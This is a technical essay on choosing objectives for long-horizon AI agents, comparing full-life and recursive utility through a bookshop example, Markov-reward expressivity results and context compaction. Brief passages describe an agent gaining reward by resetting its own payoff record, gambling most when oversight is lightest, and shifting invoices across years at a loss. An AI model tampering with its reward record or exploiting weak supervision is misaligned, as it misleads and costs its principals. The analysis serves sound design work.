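Lau's prediction holds in two of the four cases. It fails for an agent with σ = 2 and ρ = 10. If that agent expects a payoff of about 4 in the last of two periods and does not discount, its relative risk aversion is 3.6 after a past payoff of 1 and 8.4 after a past payoff of 16.

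A dislike of unevenness cannot fully explain why the past matters, since an agent with σ = ρ may strongly dislike unevenness and still ignore its past. The past matters because the two attitudes, measured by σ and ρ, differ. A designer who wants success to make an agent bolder therefore has to choose different values for σ and ρ.

### Bygones

The usual argument against counting the past is that no choice can change it. An agent should base its choice only on what that choice can affect, so two agents with the same options ahead should choose alike, even if one has already earned 10 and the other nothing.

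The full-life agent can accept that it should choose by what its choice can change. When it has already earned 10 and is choosing between a school order worth 4 and a stall that brings 1 or 9, it can still affect whether the year's total is 14 for certain or an even chance of 11 and 19. The argument against counting the past needs a stronger premise, that the value of a change cannot depend on anything the agent has to take as given. This premise is much less obvious, because whether a second income is worth having depends on the size of the first, even for someone who cannot change the first.

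People often find the argument convincing because they have sunk costs in mind, as when somebody sits through a bad film because the ticket was expensive. An agent whose full-life objective uses Lau's power functions doesn't make this mistake. Suppose the bookshop has spent 20 on a café, and can now close it and earn 5 for certain or keep it open and earn 3 for certain. The agent closes it, because it ranks sure futures by a sum in which the past term is the same for both. Its past affects only choices that involve risk. Under other full-life objectives, the past can also affect choices without risk. An agent that judges a year by its worst quarter, and has already had a quarter of 2, would be indifferent between closing the café and keeping it open, since its worst quarter would be 2 either way.

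Peter Hammond formalized the bygones argument in the 1980s. He represented a decision problem as a tree, with choices and chance events at the branching points and consequences at the tips. His condition, consequentialism, requires an agent at any point to choose based only on the consequences it can still reach. He showed that consequentialism and dynamic consistency together imply expected utility.

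Lau's agent maximises expected utility, so Hammond's result gives no reason to reject it. Whether it meets the condition depends on what we write at the tips of the decision tree. If they show the year's totals, the agent that has earned 10 faces 14 on one branch and 11 or 19 on the other, and it chooses among those totals as any agent with the same attitude to risk would. If the tips show only the profit still to come, its tree has 4 on one branch and 1 or 9 on the other. An agent that has earned nothing faces an identical tree but chooses differently, so Lau's agent violates the condition.

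Machina's *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989) defends agents that do not maximise expected utility against this kind of argument. Their preferences are not separable, meaning that the value of one part of a plan depends on the other parts. Consequentialism requires such an agent to evaluate the rest of the decision tree as though the other branches had never existed, which assumes the separability in dispute. In Machina's view, a risk the agent has borne has been consumed but may still be relevant.

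Machina defended dependence on outcomes that might have happened but didn't. His reply is more convincing for past payoffs, because the agent actually received the 10, whereas it is debatable whether anybody consumes a risk that did not materialize. A designer can therefore accept Hammond's condition for outcomes that didn't happen and still count past payoffs, by writing whole lives at the tips of the decision tree. Writing only future payoffs at the tips assumes that past and future do not interact, which Lau denies.

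So the bygones argument fails as a proof, but it draws attention to the source of the intuition for counting the past. Taking more risk after a good year seems sensible mainly because the money is usually still in the bank. A remaining-life objective already allows for that, since savings are part of the physical state. To test Lau's view, we have to imagine two people with the same savings, health, prospects and memories, one of whom had a much more comfortable youth. Someone who thinks welfare belongs to a whole life may say that this person should take more risk with a pension. I suspect most people would see no reason for the two to choose differently.

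Ignoring the past also has a drawback. A recursive agent with separate attitudes to risk and time will generally pay for news it cannot use. Kubler and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which Meissner and Pfeiffer measured what people would pay for such news. About 40% of the subjects were indifferent to its timing. The measured amounts were negatively correlated with those the Epstein–Zin formula predicts from each subject's attitudes to risk and time. This is evidence against the formula as a description of people, but it doesn't support Lau's agent, which never cares about timing, because more than half of the subjects did care.

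### The distant past weighs most

Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin raised a different objection in 1989. If an objective discounts each period by its distance from the start of life and also lets the past affect later choices, then the earliest periods affect those choices most. With a discount factor of β = 0.95, period 0 has a weight of 1 in the lifetime sum and period 50 a weight of 0.077. Period 0 therefore counts about 13 times as much as period 50, and about 169 times as much as period 100.

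Epstein makes the point with risk premiums. Suppose an agent has consumed the same amount in every period so far and now faces a small gamble. A slight change in its period-0 consumption would alter the premium it would pay to avoid the gamble more than an equal change in the previous period's consumption would. In period 50, with β = 0.95, the effect would be about 12 times as large. If the periods are years, a fifty-year-old's attitude to investments would depend much more on consumption in infancy than on consumption last year. Epstein adds that the problem remains even if each period's utility depends on recent consumption, as in models of habit.

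Lau answers that this is what discounting means. An agent with β below 1 gives more weight to earlier consumption, and if its ranking of whole lives never changes, it will still do so once that consumption is in the past. He adds in a footnote that a mortal agent does not need to discount, since its lifetime utility is finite anyway, and that some studies have found people with negative discount rates.

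His answer is consistent, but whether it is plausible depends on why the agent discounts. One common reason is that it might not survive to enjoy later consumption, and Lau suggests reading β partly in this way. An agent with a 0.95 chance of surviving each period starts with a 7.7% chance of reaching period 50. Once it gets there, every life it might still have includes all of periods 0 to 50. If it still gave period 50 a weight of 0.077, it would be ignoring its own survival. The designer can avoid this by treating the date of death as an uncertain feature of the agent's life and giving equal weight to every period it lives through, so that once the agent reaches period 50, that period counts as much as period 0.

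The mistake does no harm under a discounted sum, where the past drops out anyway.

The other common reason for discounting is impatience, against which Epstein's objection is stronger. Impatient people want things sooner rather than later, counting from now. That gives them no reason to think, at fifty, that their first year was 13 times as important as the present one. The designer cannot fix this by giving payoffs less weight the further they are in the past, because an agent whose weights shift in that way breaks its plans. An impatient agent that keeps to its plans and is influenced by its past will be influenced most by its earliest periods, at least if its objective has Lau's form. The simplest remedy is not to discount, which is possible for any task with a known end.

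### Egyptology

Another objection comes from population ethics, which studies how many people should exist and how well off they should be. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) discussed the Average Principle, which ranks an outcome as worse if the average quality of life of everyone who ever lives is lower. Suppose ten people have lived so far, each with a welfare of 8. Adding a child with a welfare of 6 lowers the average to about 7.8, so the principle counts the birth as bad. If the ten each had a welfare of 4, the same child would raise the average to about 4.2, and the principle would count the birth as good. Yet the child's life is the same in both cases, and nobody else is affected. Parfit objected that "research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to our decision whether to have children".

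In *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023) credit the objection to a 1981 article by Jeff McMahan and trace it to a lack of separability. The objection applies to any view on which the people already in a population can affect which of two additions to it is better.

The Average Principle concerns how many people should exist, but the same objection applies to choices under risk for a fixed group of people. Fleurbaey (2010), in *Assessing risky social situations*, proposed ranking social policies by the "expected equally distributed equivalent". For each possible outcome, he finds the level of welfare that, if everybody had it, would be exactly as good as that outcome. He then takes the expected value of that level. This is Lau's method applied to people instead of periods, with a linear function v.

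Suppose there are two people, an Egyptian who died long ago and a patient alive today. We find the equal level by averaging the square roots of their welfare and squaring the result. The patient can have a safe treatment that gives a welfare of 9, or a risky one that gives 25 or 0 with equal probability.

| Egyptian's welfare | Value of the safe treatment | Value of the risky treatment | Choice |
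|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.25 | 6.63 | risky |
| 16 | 12.25 | 12.13 | safe |

So a historian's discovery about the Egyptian could change the patient's treatment. The criterion penalizes inequality, and a failed treatment leaves the patient further behind a prosperous Egyptian than a poor one. The patient ranks treatments by expected welfare and so prefers the risky one, which averages 12.5. If the Egyptian was prosperous, the criterion overrides that preference, even though the choice affects only the patient. Fleurbaey's article includes a result on this general tension between penalizing inequality and respecting what people prefer before they know the outcome.

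Economists call the missing property "independence of the utilities of the dead". *Inequality aversion and separability in social risk evaluation* (2013) shows that criteria in Fleurbaey's class have this property only if they are utilitarian or take a special multiplicative form. The multiplicative form allows any degree of inequality aversion, but only if individual utilities stay within certain limits.

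If we multiply the two people's welfare and take the square root, the Egyptian's welfare contributes the same factor to the value of every treatment. The safe treatment is worth 3 times that factor and the risky one 2.5 times, so the safe treatment is better whatever the historian finds. This method has to exclude a welfare of zero, because an Egyptian at zero would make every treatment worthless. Past payoffs also became a common factor, and so cancelled, when the agent had exponential utility or when σ was 1 in Lau's formula.

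### How far one's own past resembles ancient Egypt

The objection about Egyptians may not apply to an agent's own past. Tarsney and colleagues do not think that every failure of separability is equally bad. They mention an egalitarian who objects to inequality only between people with some morally significant relation, such as members of one political community. This view also lets the welfare of unaffected people bear on a choice, but they don't find that absurd in the way that Egyptology is. The patient has no such relation to the Egyptian, but a person's earlier years are much more closely related to their present, and many people think a hard youth gives some claim to an easier old age.

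This defence works better for the recent past than for the distant past. Tarsney and colleagues point out that a chain of significant relations may connect somebody today to an ancient Egyptian without any direct relation between the two. Similarly, memories, projects and commitments closely connect each year of a life with the next, but an eighty-year-old may have few direct connections with the child they were at five. With discounting, Lau's objective gives the most weight to the distant past, where the defence is weakest.

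The Egyptology argument also creates a problem for people who would use it to support recursive utility. Parfit considered restricting the Average Principle to people alive now or in the future. How well the Egyptians lived would then no longer matter, but how well people will live centuries from now would, because a child born today is more likely to lower the average if the future is very prosperous. Parfit found the welfare of these future people just as irrelevant.

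Recursive utility has a similar limitation. A recursive agent that adds up its payoffs and has a logarithmic attitude to risk takes the school order over the stall, as before, when it has already earned 10 and has nothing to come. If it has instead earned nothing but will receive a sure 10 next quarter, which it cannot borrow against, it values the stall at √(11 × 19), or about 14.5, and the order at 14, so it takes the stall. The agent has no control over the 10 in either case, but the 10 affects its choice only when it lies in the future.

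If a choice should never depend on payoffs it cannot affect, the argument rules out this agent as well as Lau's. Tarsney and colleagues note that the simplest way to avoid all such objections is full separability, which under some further plausible assumptions leads to a sum. For an agent acting over time, this is the discounted sum, in which a single curve sets attitudes to both risk and time. Anyone who uses a recursive objective to separate the two attitudes needs a reason to exclude past payoffs that does not also exclude future ones. The practical reason, that the agent can do without a record of the past, meets this condition. The Egyptology objection does not, because it also excludes future payoffs that the choice cannot affect.

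### When a group cannot ignore the past

An objective may also have to combine the preferences of several people. In *The aggregation of preferences*, Zuber (2011) asked whether aggregated preferences can ignore the past. A small example shows that they sometimes can't, even if each person's preferences can.

Suppose two partners, Ann and Ben, own the bookshop. As derived earlier, each partner's utility is a reward for the current quarter plus a multiplier times the value of the future, so neither partner's ranking of future plans depends on the past. The multiplier is 0.6 after a good quarter and 0.9 after a bad one. At the start, they agree to maximise the sum of their utilities.

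In quarter 1 they can choose a plan worth 10 to Ann and 4 to Ben, or one worth 5 to Ann and 8 to Ben. If Ann had the good quarter, the first plan scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.9 × 4 = 9.6 and the second scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.9 × 8 = 10.2, so they choose the second. If Ben had the good quarter, the scores are 11.4 and 9.3, and they choose the first.

The past affects the group's choice by changing the two partners' relative weights. If they forgot who had the good quarter and gave both futures equal weight, they would always choose the first plan, which would break their original agreement whenever Ann had done well. The bygones argument therefore needs some care when an agent acts for more than one person, because a rule that ignores the past may fail to carry out an agreement between people who each ignore the past themselves.

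### Where the life begins

A full-life objective needs a first period, and moving it can change what the agent does. Suppose the bookshop agent ignores unevenness (σ = 0), has a logarithmic attitude to risk (ρ = 1) and does not discount. The shop has earned the same profit every quarter, and the agent is in its last quarter. Its relative risk aversion towards a small gamble on that quarter's profit is 1 if its life began that quarter, 0.2 if it began a year earlier and about 0.02 if it began ten years earlier, even though the shop and the gamble are the same. Discounting strengthens this dependence because each period added at the beginning carries more weight than any later one. With β = 0.95, the ten-year figure drops to about 0.007.

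Epstein shows that doing without a first period, though convenient, brings back the original problem. He considers an expected-utility agent with an infinite past. Its preferences may depend on its consumption history but not on the date, and it discounts the future when consumption is constant. He finds that making such an agent more risk-averse would change its ranking of sure streams or violate at least one of these conditions.

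Applying a concave function h to lifetime utility would make the agent more cautious about a gamble in proportion to how much the gamble affects lifetime utility. When consumption is constant, the past and future look the same at every date, so lifetime utility is the same, and so is the curvature of h at that point. But because of discounting, a gamble ten periods away affects lifetime utility less than the same gamble today. The agent would therefore be less cautious about the gamble in advance than when it arrived, so its ranking would depend on the date. Lau's objective avoids this problem only because its weights are counted from a fixed beginning.

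Lau sets the first period at birth. For a person, that choice is at least not arbitrary, though one could ask whether consumption in infancy should affect a pension plan. A company that has changed owners has no equally obvious first period, and neither do many AI agents.

With power functions, the starting date matters only through the running total unless σ is 1, which makes the difficulty smaller. Designers who disagree about when the shop's life began can then discuss a single number, the opening balance. In the choice between the order and the stall, the agent chooses the order if the opening balance is below 3.5 and the stall if it is above. A designer could also set the balance to produce a suitable degree of caution at the start, without claiming that it describes anybody's past. If σ equals ρ, the starting date makes no difference. If σ is 1 and ρ is not, the size of past payoffs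 cancels out, but the number of past periods still matters. With ρ = 3 and no discounting, an agent in its last quarter has a relative risk aversion of 3 if its life began that quarter and 1.4 if it began a year earlier.

An agent's life could also be divided into fixed blocks. The bookshop agent could maximise the sum, over all years, of the logarithm of each year's total profit. It would then need to remember only the current year, and it would keep to its plans, because completed years are separate terms in the sum and don't affect how later choices compare. Grill defended a similar view in population ethics in 2023, which averages welfare within each generation and adds up the averages. Tarsney and colleagues reply that the Egyptology objection still applies within a generation. An ancient Mesoamerican deciding whether to have a child would have to consider the welfare of Egyptians across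 the Atlantic, merely because they were alive at the same time.

In another case, delaying one person's birth and making all three people worse off by 1 raises the total score from 37 to 45. The delay moves a person of middling welfare from a generation where she lowers the average to one where she raises it.

Annual blocks can lead to similar manoeuvres. Suppose the shop will make 10 this year and 2 next year, and the agent can delay an invoice for 4 from 31 December to 1 January at a cost of 1. The profits become 6 and 5. Since 6 × 5 is more than 10 × 2, the sum of the two years' logarithms rises, so the agent delays the invoice even though the total falls from 12 to 11. An agent that applied the logarithm to the total over both years would refuse. The more even split may be worth the cost if the shop's rent falls due each January and the owner cannot save for it, but if the year is only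 an accounting convention, the delay loses money for no benefit.

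## Choosing an objective for a long-horizon AI agent

An AI agent on a long task spends much of its time dealing with the results of its own earlier actions. A coding agent that breaks a test in its first hour may have to repair it in its tenth. A remaining-life objective already accounts for the broken test because it is part of the current state, so such results alone are not a reason to make the objective depend on past actions.

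To find out whether a task needs more than that, the designer can imagine two copies of the agent that reach the same state by different routes. The designer can then ask whether the principal, the person or organisation the agent works for, would want them to choose differently. If so, the description of the state may be incomplete. For example, one copy may have annoyed a supplier by paying late, in which case the designer should add the supplier's goodwill to the state and leave the objective unchanged. The objective needs to depend on the past only if the principal would still want different choices once the state included every fact that helps to predict what happens next.

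### Tasks that a Markov reward cannot express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks a designer can express with a Markov reward. They considered tasks specified as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the sequences of states and actions that policies produce. For each kind of specification, they proved that some tasks have no Markov reward that expresses them.

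In one of their examples, an agent on a grid may choose any direction but must then keep to it, and the state records only its position. A smaller example of theirs shows the difficulty more clearly. Suppose the bookshop has busy weeks and quiet weeks, and the owner is equally happy with a sale in every busy week and no quiet ones, or in every quiet week and no busy ones. A reward that makes both of these policies optimal must make holding a sale and not holding one equally good in busy weeks, and also in quiet weeks. Holding a sale every week, or never, is then optimal too.

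Adding a little of the agent's history to the state solves both problems. If the state includes the direction of the last move, the designer can penalise a change of direction. If it includes what the shop did in the most recent week of the other kind, the designer can penalise doing the same again. In these tasks, the agent's past actions matter regardless of the payoffs they brought.

Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly all of their settings, some sets had no suitable reward, and such sets became more common as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists, but the designer has to know the environment to use it. Even if a task has a suitable reward in each of two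 environments, there may be no single reward that works in both.

Instead of relying on memory, a designer can use several Markov rewards together. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that these can pick out any set of deterministic policies. For the bookshop, one reward could require a sale in at least one kind of week, and another could require a sale in at most one kind.

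Some goals that combine several rewards also can't be expressed as a single Markov reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, showed that one Markov reward can replace several only if the agent maximises a weighted sum of them. Suppose the agent works for Ann and Ben again, and each quarter it can do one unit of good for one of them. If its goal is to make the worse-off partner as well off as possible, it has to help whoever is behind, so it needs to know how much each has already received.

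Skalse and Abate's result on risk concerns two rewards with the same constant discount factor, of at least 0.5. If their discounted totals rank every possible sequence in the same order, one total must be a straight-line function of the other. No Markov reward can therefore reproduce the logarithm, square root or exponential of a discounted total. A Markov reward did reproduce the exponential of an undiscounted total earlier, but only with a multiplier that varied from step to step, which they do not allow.

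They note an exception for environments that branch like a tree, so that only one path leads to each state. A Markov reward can produce any transformation of the total in such an environment. This is another case of storing the past, because the current state in a tree reveals the whole history. The designer would need to know the environment in detail to write such a reward, and the reward would not work in a different environment.

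Some goals are hard to express as a reward for reasons unrelated to the past, so a record of past profits would not help. For example, an owner might want the agent always to be *able* to return unsold stock, without wanting it to return any. Skalse and Abate show that a Markov reward can express this kind of goal in one known environment but not in all environments at once.

In principle, a designer can always write a reward that uses the whole history. Bowling and colleagues define this reward as the change in utility at each step, and the four standard axioms of expected utility are enough for it to exist. But calculating it may require a complete memory of the past. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compared 17 ways of specifying an objective and found none that was both dominant in what it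 could express and easy to optimise with current methods. A designer therefore has good reason to add only the memory that the task needs.

### Two principals with different discount rates

An agent may need a history-dependent reward even if each principal's objective is an ordinary discounted sum of rewards. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) proves that an agent whose ranking of plans depends only on the current state cannot meet all of the following conditions, which look harmless. The principals and the agent all satisfy the axioms of expected utility and dynamic consistency. If every principal is indifferent between two plans, so is the agent. The agent can serve principals with any preferences that satisfy these axioms, and each principal's preferences affect the agent's ranking.

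The core of the proof is short. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, the agent must rank plans by a weighted sum of its principals' values,

w₁V₁ + w₂V₂.

If the principals have discount factors β₁ and β₂, the agent today gives their values for next quarter weights of w₁β₁ and w₂β₂. When next quarter comes, an agent that ignores its history uses w₁ and w₂ again. It can keep to its plans in every case only if the two pairs of weights have the same ratio, which requires β₁ = β₂.

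Pitis illustrates the problem with a person torn between work and play, but his numbers also fit the two partners. Each quarter the agent can either hold an event, which is worth 0.5 to Ann and nothing to Ben, or repair the building, which is worth 0.3 to Ben and nothing to Ann. Ann's discount factor is 0.5 and Ben's is 0.9. The agent gives them equal weight at the start.

| Plan | Value to Ann | Value to Ben | Sum |
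|---|---|---|---|
| Events for ever | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Repairs for ever | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| One event, then repairs for ever | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Two events, then repairs for ever | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to hold one event and then make repairs. But if the agent gives the partners equal weight again in quarter 1, it faces the same table and puts off the repairs for another quarter. It does this every quarter and ends up with the worst plan in the table. The restarting agent behaves the same way, although neither partner would do so alone.

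To keep to its plan, the agent has to multiply each partner's weight by that partner's discount factor every quarter. In quarter 1, Ann's weight is 0.5 and Ben's is 0.9. An event is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and repairs are worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the agent begins the repairs. The agent has to store one extra number for each partner.

This agent only has to know the date, because under Pitis's rule the weights after t quarters are 0.5ᵗ and 0.9ᵗ whatever the agent has done. Pitis says it must remember having chosen play before, but his own rule doesn't require that. The agent does need a record of events when the discount factors depend on what happens, which his theorem also allows, as in Ann and Ben's earlier preferences, which gave the future less weight after a good quarter.

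Consistency also has a drawback here, because after ten quarters Ann's weight is only about 0.3% of Ben's and the agent will do almost nothing for her. Pitis sees this as a strong case against relying on dynamic consistency over a long horizon, since the first period's preferences would bind every later generation. He proposes a compromise called historical discounting, in which the agent mixes a small share of the current generation's weights back in at each step. If that share is 5% and the partners' preferences stay the same, Ann's weight falls to 58% of Ben's after one quarter and eventually settles at about 11%. The agent still holds one event and then makes repairs, but it would hold another event if Ann had enough to gain.

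Pitis also tried the method on preferences that change over the first ten steps, from wanting to play now to wanting to play occasionally. He scored each policy by the first step's preferences. An agent that considered only its current preferences scored 2.635, one that always followed the first step's preferences scored 3.200, and one with the 5% share scored 3.163 and still adapted to the new preferences eventually. That small loss in score may be worth accepting for an agent that will outlast its first owners.

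### Rewards for whole trajectories

Developers often train language-model agents on one reward for a whole trajectory, the full record of a model's outputs, its use of tools and the results. *SALT* (2025) describes the standard set-up, in which the agent acts and observes until the task ends and then receives a single number. In *ReSum* (2025), which concerns agents that search for information, the reward is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The training method compares each run with other attempts at the same question and gives every part of the run the same credit for the result.

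A reward like this gives little guidance about individual steps. *TRACE* (2026) points out that such a reward can rank a successful run above a failed one but can't separate the useful tool calls in a run from the redundant or harmful ones. A survey, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), describes this problem of assigning credit as the main bottleneck in reinforcement learning for language models.

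A reward that scores the whole run doesn't necessarily give the agent an objective like Lau's, or mean that past payoffs should affect its later choices. If the score depends only on whether a finished program passes its tests, the agent needs to know the program's current state but not how it got there. Whether past payoffs matter depends on the shape of the score. In the table, the bookshop agent receives one score at the end of the year and has one choice left, between a school order worth 4 and a stall that brings 1 or 9 with equal probability.

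| Profit so far | Score is the total | Score is the logarithm of the total | Score is 1 if the total reaches 12, otherwise 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | stall | order | either |
| 5 | stall | stall | stall |
| 10 | stall | stall | order |

The agent's past doesn't affect its choice when the score is the total itself, but it does under the other two scores. The logarithmic agent gambles once it has enough in reserve to absorb a loss. The agent with a target gambles when only a gamble can reach the target, and plays safe when the order is enough. A designer who rewards an agent for reaching a target may therefore see it take more risks after a poor year, the reverse of what Lau expected from an agent with a poor past.

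### What remains of the past after a summary

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent on a long task eventually has more history than the model can read. The usual solution is context compaction. As *Slipstream* (2026) describes it, the agent pauses while a model summarizes the earlier text, then continues with the summary in place of that text, as though it were the original record. Many systems do this well before they reach the limit. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), compaction is part of the basic loop shared by OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and most other popular agents.

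*Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that summarizing removes 90% to 99% of the text and that the model may keep different things on different runs. *KVMem* (2026) states formally that two different histories can produce the same summary, and that the agent then can't reliably answer any later question that depends on the difference between them. An agent with Lau's objective faces such a question at every risky choice, because it needs to know its running total. The logarithmic agent, for example, should take the order when its total is 3 and the stall when its total is 8, but it can't tell which to take if its summary is the same in both cases.

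Repeated compaction makes matters worse because, as *CliffCompaction* (2026) observes, summarising a summary loses more each time. Its method discards everything from before the previous compaction and relies on whatever the agent has carried forward in its recent work. This works well in coding sessions of millions of tokens (the units of text that a model processes), probably in part because the agent can still read the code. An agent running the bookshop, however, cannot tell from the stock how much profit the owner has already received.

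Other methods choose more carefully what to keep. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), on agents that operate a computer's screen, gives the example of an agent that keeps a value from a spreadsheet, the name of the source file and a reminder to export the result. In *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) had agents work on each subtask separately and then reduce it to a short note on the outcome, which let the agents work with a tenth of the active text.

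Developers can also train a model to write better summaries. In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a model on its task and its summaries together, and it solved 6.6 percentage points more of the problems in a coding benchmark than the original model did with compaction. But *RECAP* (2026) notes that the reward for a whole run is weak evidence of how good any one summary was, because a summary's effect depends on many later actions and perhaps on further summaries. A more basic problem for Lau's objective is that training on task success teaches a model to keep what helps it succeed, so the model has no reason to learn to record past payoffs if success never depended on them. The designer should therefore have ordinary software keep the total payoff in a ledger and show it to the agent after every compaction.

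### Comparing the two objectives on a long task

No published work seems to apply Lau's objective to an AI agent. The closest methods are those in risk-averse control that add a running total to the state. The comparison below is therefore inferred from the properties of the two objectives and has not been tested on real agents.

The first consideration is whether the task has a known end. Lau fixes the objective at birth and assumes a known last period. This fits an assignment to run the shop for one year, but an agent that runs it indefinitely has no last period. If such an agent doesn't discount and its utility is logarithmic in total profit, its aversion to a risk of a given size gradually disappears as it earns more. It values the stall, whose takings average 5, at 4.46 after earning 10 and at 4.92 after earning 100. If it discounts, its earliest quarters always have the most influence.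 An Epstein–Zin agent avoids both problems because, with an endless horizon, it makes the same choice in the same state in year 1 and in year 20.

Even on a fixed mission, the owner may not want an agent that takes more risk after success. With 100 already earned, the logarithmic agent would accept an even chance of winning 100 or losing any amount below 50. With 10 earned, it would accept an even chance of winning 10 only if the possible loss were below 5. The owner may have already spent the first 100 and would then have to cover a loss with other money. Success may also lead the owner to check on the agent less often, so the agent would take its largest gambles under the least supervision. With power functions, a designer who needs a full-life objective can make the agent take less risk after success by setting σ above 1 and ρ above σ.

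If a restart erases the full-life agent's total, it becomes the restarting agent. The same happens in a handover if the new model begins at zero. Attaching the total to the mission instead of the agent solves this problem. Three models could then run the shop in turn and pass on a single number. This departs from Lau's picture of a person with one life, but it suits software better, because a model may work for thousands of clients and the bookshop's owner doesn't care what it earned for the others. The recursive agent's successor needs only the physical state, which it would have to receive anyway.

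An owner who runs copies of an agent must also decide whose profits to count in the total. Suppose the shop has earned nothing so far and the owner runs two copies of the logarithmic agent. Each chooses between its own school order and its own stall. If each copy counts only its own profit, both take the order, for a total of 8. One order and one stall would bring a total of 5 or 13, which is worth √(5 × 13), or about 8.06, under the owner's objective. The copies are too cautious because each ignores the other's profit, which would make a bad result at the stall less damaging.

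They can also take too much risk. If the shop had already earned 10, each copy would take its stall. With both stalls at the same fair, the owner would end up with a total of 12 or 28, depending on the weather. That gamble is worth 18.3, while one order and one stall would be worth 18.6. When the copies later merge their records, the designer must also make sure the original 10 counts only once.

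A recursive agent with copies has a similar problem, because its utility is also a curved function of the copies' combined profit. Two objectives are easier to divide among copies. Under a plain sum, each copy can maximise its own expected profit. Under the exponential of an undiscounted total, the copies can decide separately if their risks are independent, because each copy's profit then contributes a separate factor to expected utility, just as past profit did. They would have to coordinate if they shared a risk, such as the same weather.

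### Wrong records and useless news

A full-life agent can choose badly if its record of past earnings is wrong. If the logarithmic agent has earned 10 but its record shows 0, it takes the order instead of the better stall and loses the equivalent of about 0.46. If it has earned nothing but its record shows 10, it gives up the order's sure 4 for the stall, which it should value at only 3. In this example, an overstated total does about twice as much harm as an understated one. An agent that knows its record may be wrong can average over the totals it thinks possible. If 0 and 10 are equally likely, it takes the order.

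Anyone who can edit the record can change how much risk the agent takes. The agent might also gain from editing it, depending on how the designer sets the reward. If the agent's objective is the actual total, a false record can only lead it to worse choices. But if it receives its square-root score in the instalments described earlier, and the software calculates each instalment from the record, it could gain by resetting the record to zero. With 100 on the record, an unpenalised reset would raise its reward for the next 100 of profit from about 4.1 to 10. The agent should therefore be able to read the record but not write to it.

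The recursive agent has no such record to lose, but its preference about when news arrives can mislead the owner. An Epstein–Zin agent that prefers early news might buy an expensive sales forecast after its orders were final, and an observer could mistake this for careful planning. One that prefers late news might delay an audit of sales it could no longer affect, even if the owner badly needed the audit. Lau's agent would do neither for the sake of timing alone, so its spending on information is easier to interpret.

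### Learning and checking

Lau's objective fits the way developers already train language-model agents. It scores each finished run, so a developer can run a task many times and adjust the model to raise the average score. The agent still needs its total so far as an input, and a single score at the end still doesn't identify which actions contributed to it.

No score for finished runs can represent an Epstein–Zin agent's preferences unless γ equals 1/ψ. The agent can value the same payments differently depending on when it learns the outcome, but the finished runs are the same either way, so their average score is the same too. A record of one run doesn't show what else might have happened, so a developer training such an agent has to estimate this at each step.

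However, the recursive agent is easier to predict. Suppose the owner tests the logarithmic full-life agent in a simulation before giving it the shop. The simulation starts with a total of zero, and the agent takes the order. In the real shop, after earning 10, it takes the stall. The owner could think that the agent malfunctioned, or that it behaved differently in the simulation because it knew about the test, when it was only following its objective. Tests of a full-life agent therefore have to cover the range of totals it might reach, while a recursive agent should choose the same way whenever the physical state is the same.

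The owner also needs a reliable history to check a past choice. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of the source code of coding agents, found that only Gemini CLI checks its own summaries, by asking the model whether they omit anything critical. Another agent in the survey keeps the original log when it shortens the model's context, so a person can replay the session. The bookshop owner could use a log like that to recalculate the total and see whether a surprising gamble agreed with the objective.

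### A guide from the task to the objective

This guide combines the earlier results with the comparison above. The formulas behind it are published, but matching them to tasks for AI agents is inference. The last column lists what the agent must store beyond the physical state.

| Feature of the task | Objective | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|
| The principal can absorb losses and wants the highest average result | Sum of payoffs, discounted if the principal is impatient | None |
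| Each period's payoff has to cover that period's needs | Discounted sum of curved utilities | None |
| The mission has a deadline, the stakes are of known size, and caution should stay the same | Exponential of the undiscounted total | None |
| The mission has a deadline, and past payoffs change how much risk the principal can bear | Lau's objective, counted from the start of the mission | A running total |
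| The task has no end, and the principal needs separate attitudes to risk and time | Recursive utility with a small timing premium | None |
| Several principals discount at different rates | Weighted sum of their values, with weights that change each period | The date, or one weight for each principal if the discount factors vary |
| The principal cares about the agent's own conduct, such as whether it keeps a promise | Sum of payoffs, with a penalty for breaking the rule | The past action that the rule refers to |

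Before choosing Lau's objective, the designer should find out whether and how past payoffs still affect the future. Profit that is still in the bank belongs in the physical state, and profit that is gone and affects nothing later is a weak reason to take more risk. The best case for a running total is when the money is gone but the amount earned still affects the owner's future. Suppose a bank will renew the shop's loan only after looking at the whole year's profit. The agent should then know the profit so far when it decides how much risk to take in the last quarter.

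In that example, the total also helps predict what the bank will do. A designer who knows the bank's rule could add the total to the state and reward the agent for what the renewed loan is worth. Lau's objective is more useful when the owner cares about the year's result but can't say exactly what depends on it. The owner can still answer questions about steady profits and gambles between them, and the designer can use the answers to choose σ and ρ.

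Some tasks combine several of these features. An agent that runs the shop indefinitely for an owner who reviews it each January could use Lau's objective within each year and add up the yearly values, as long as the designer stops it from delaying invoices to move profit from one year into the next. If the agent must also keep its promises to suppliers, it needs a list of open promises, which the designer should store separately from the total.
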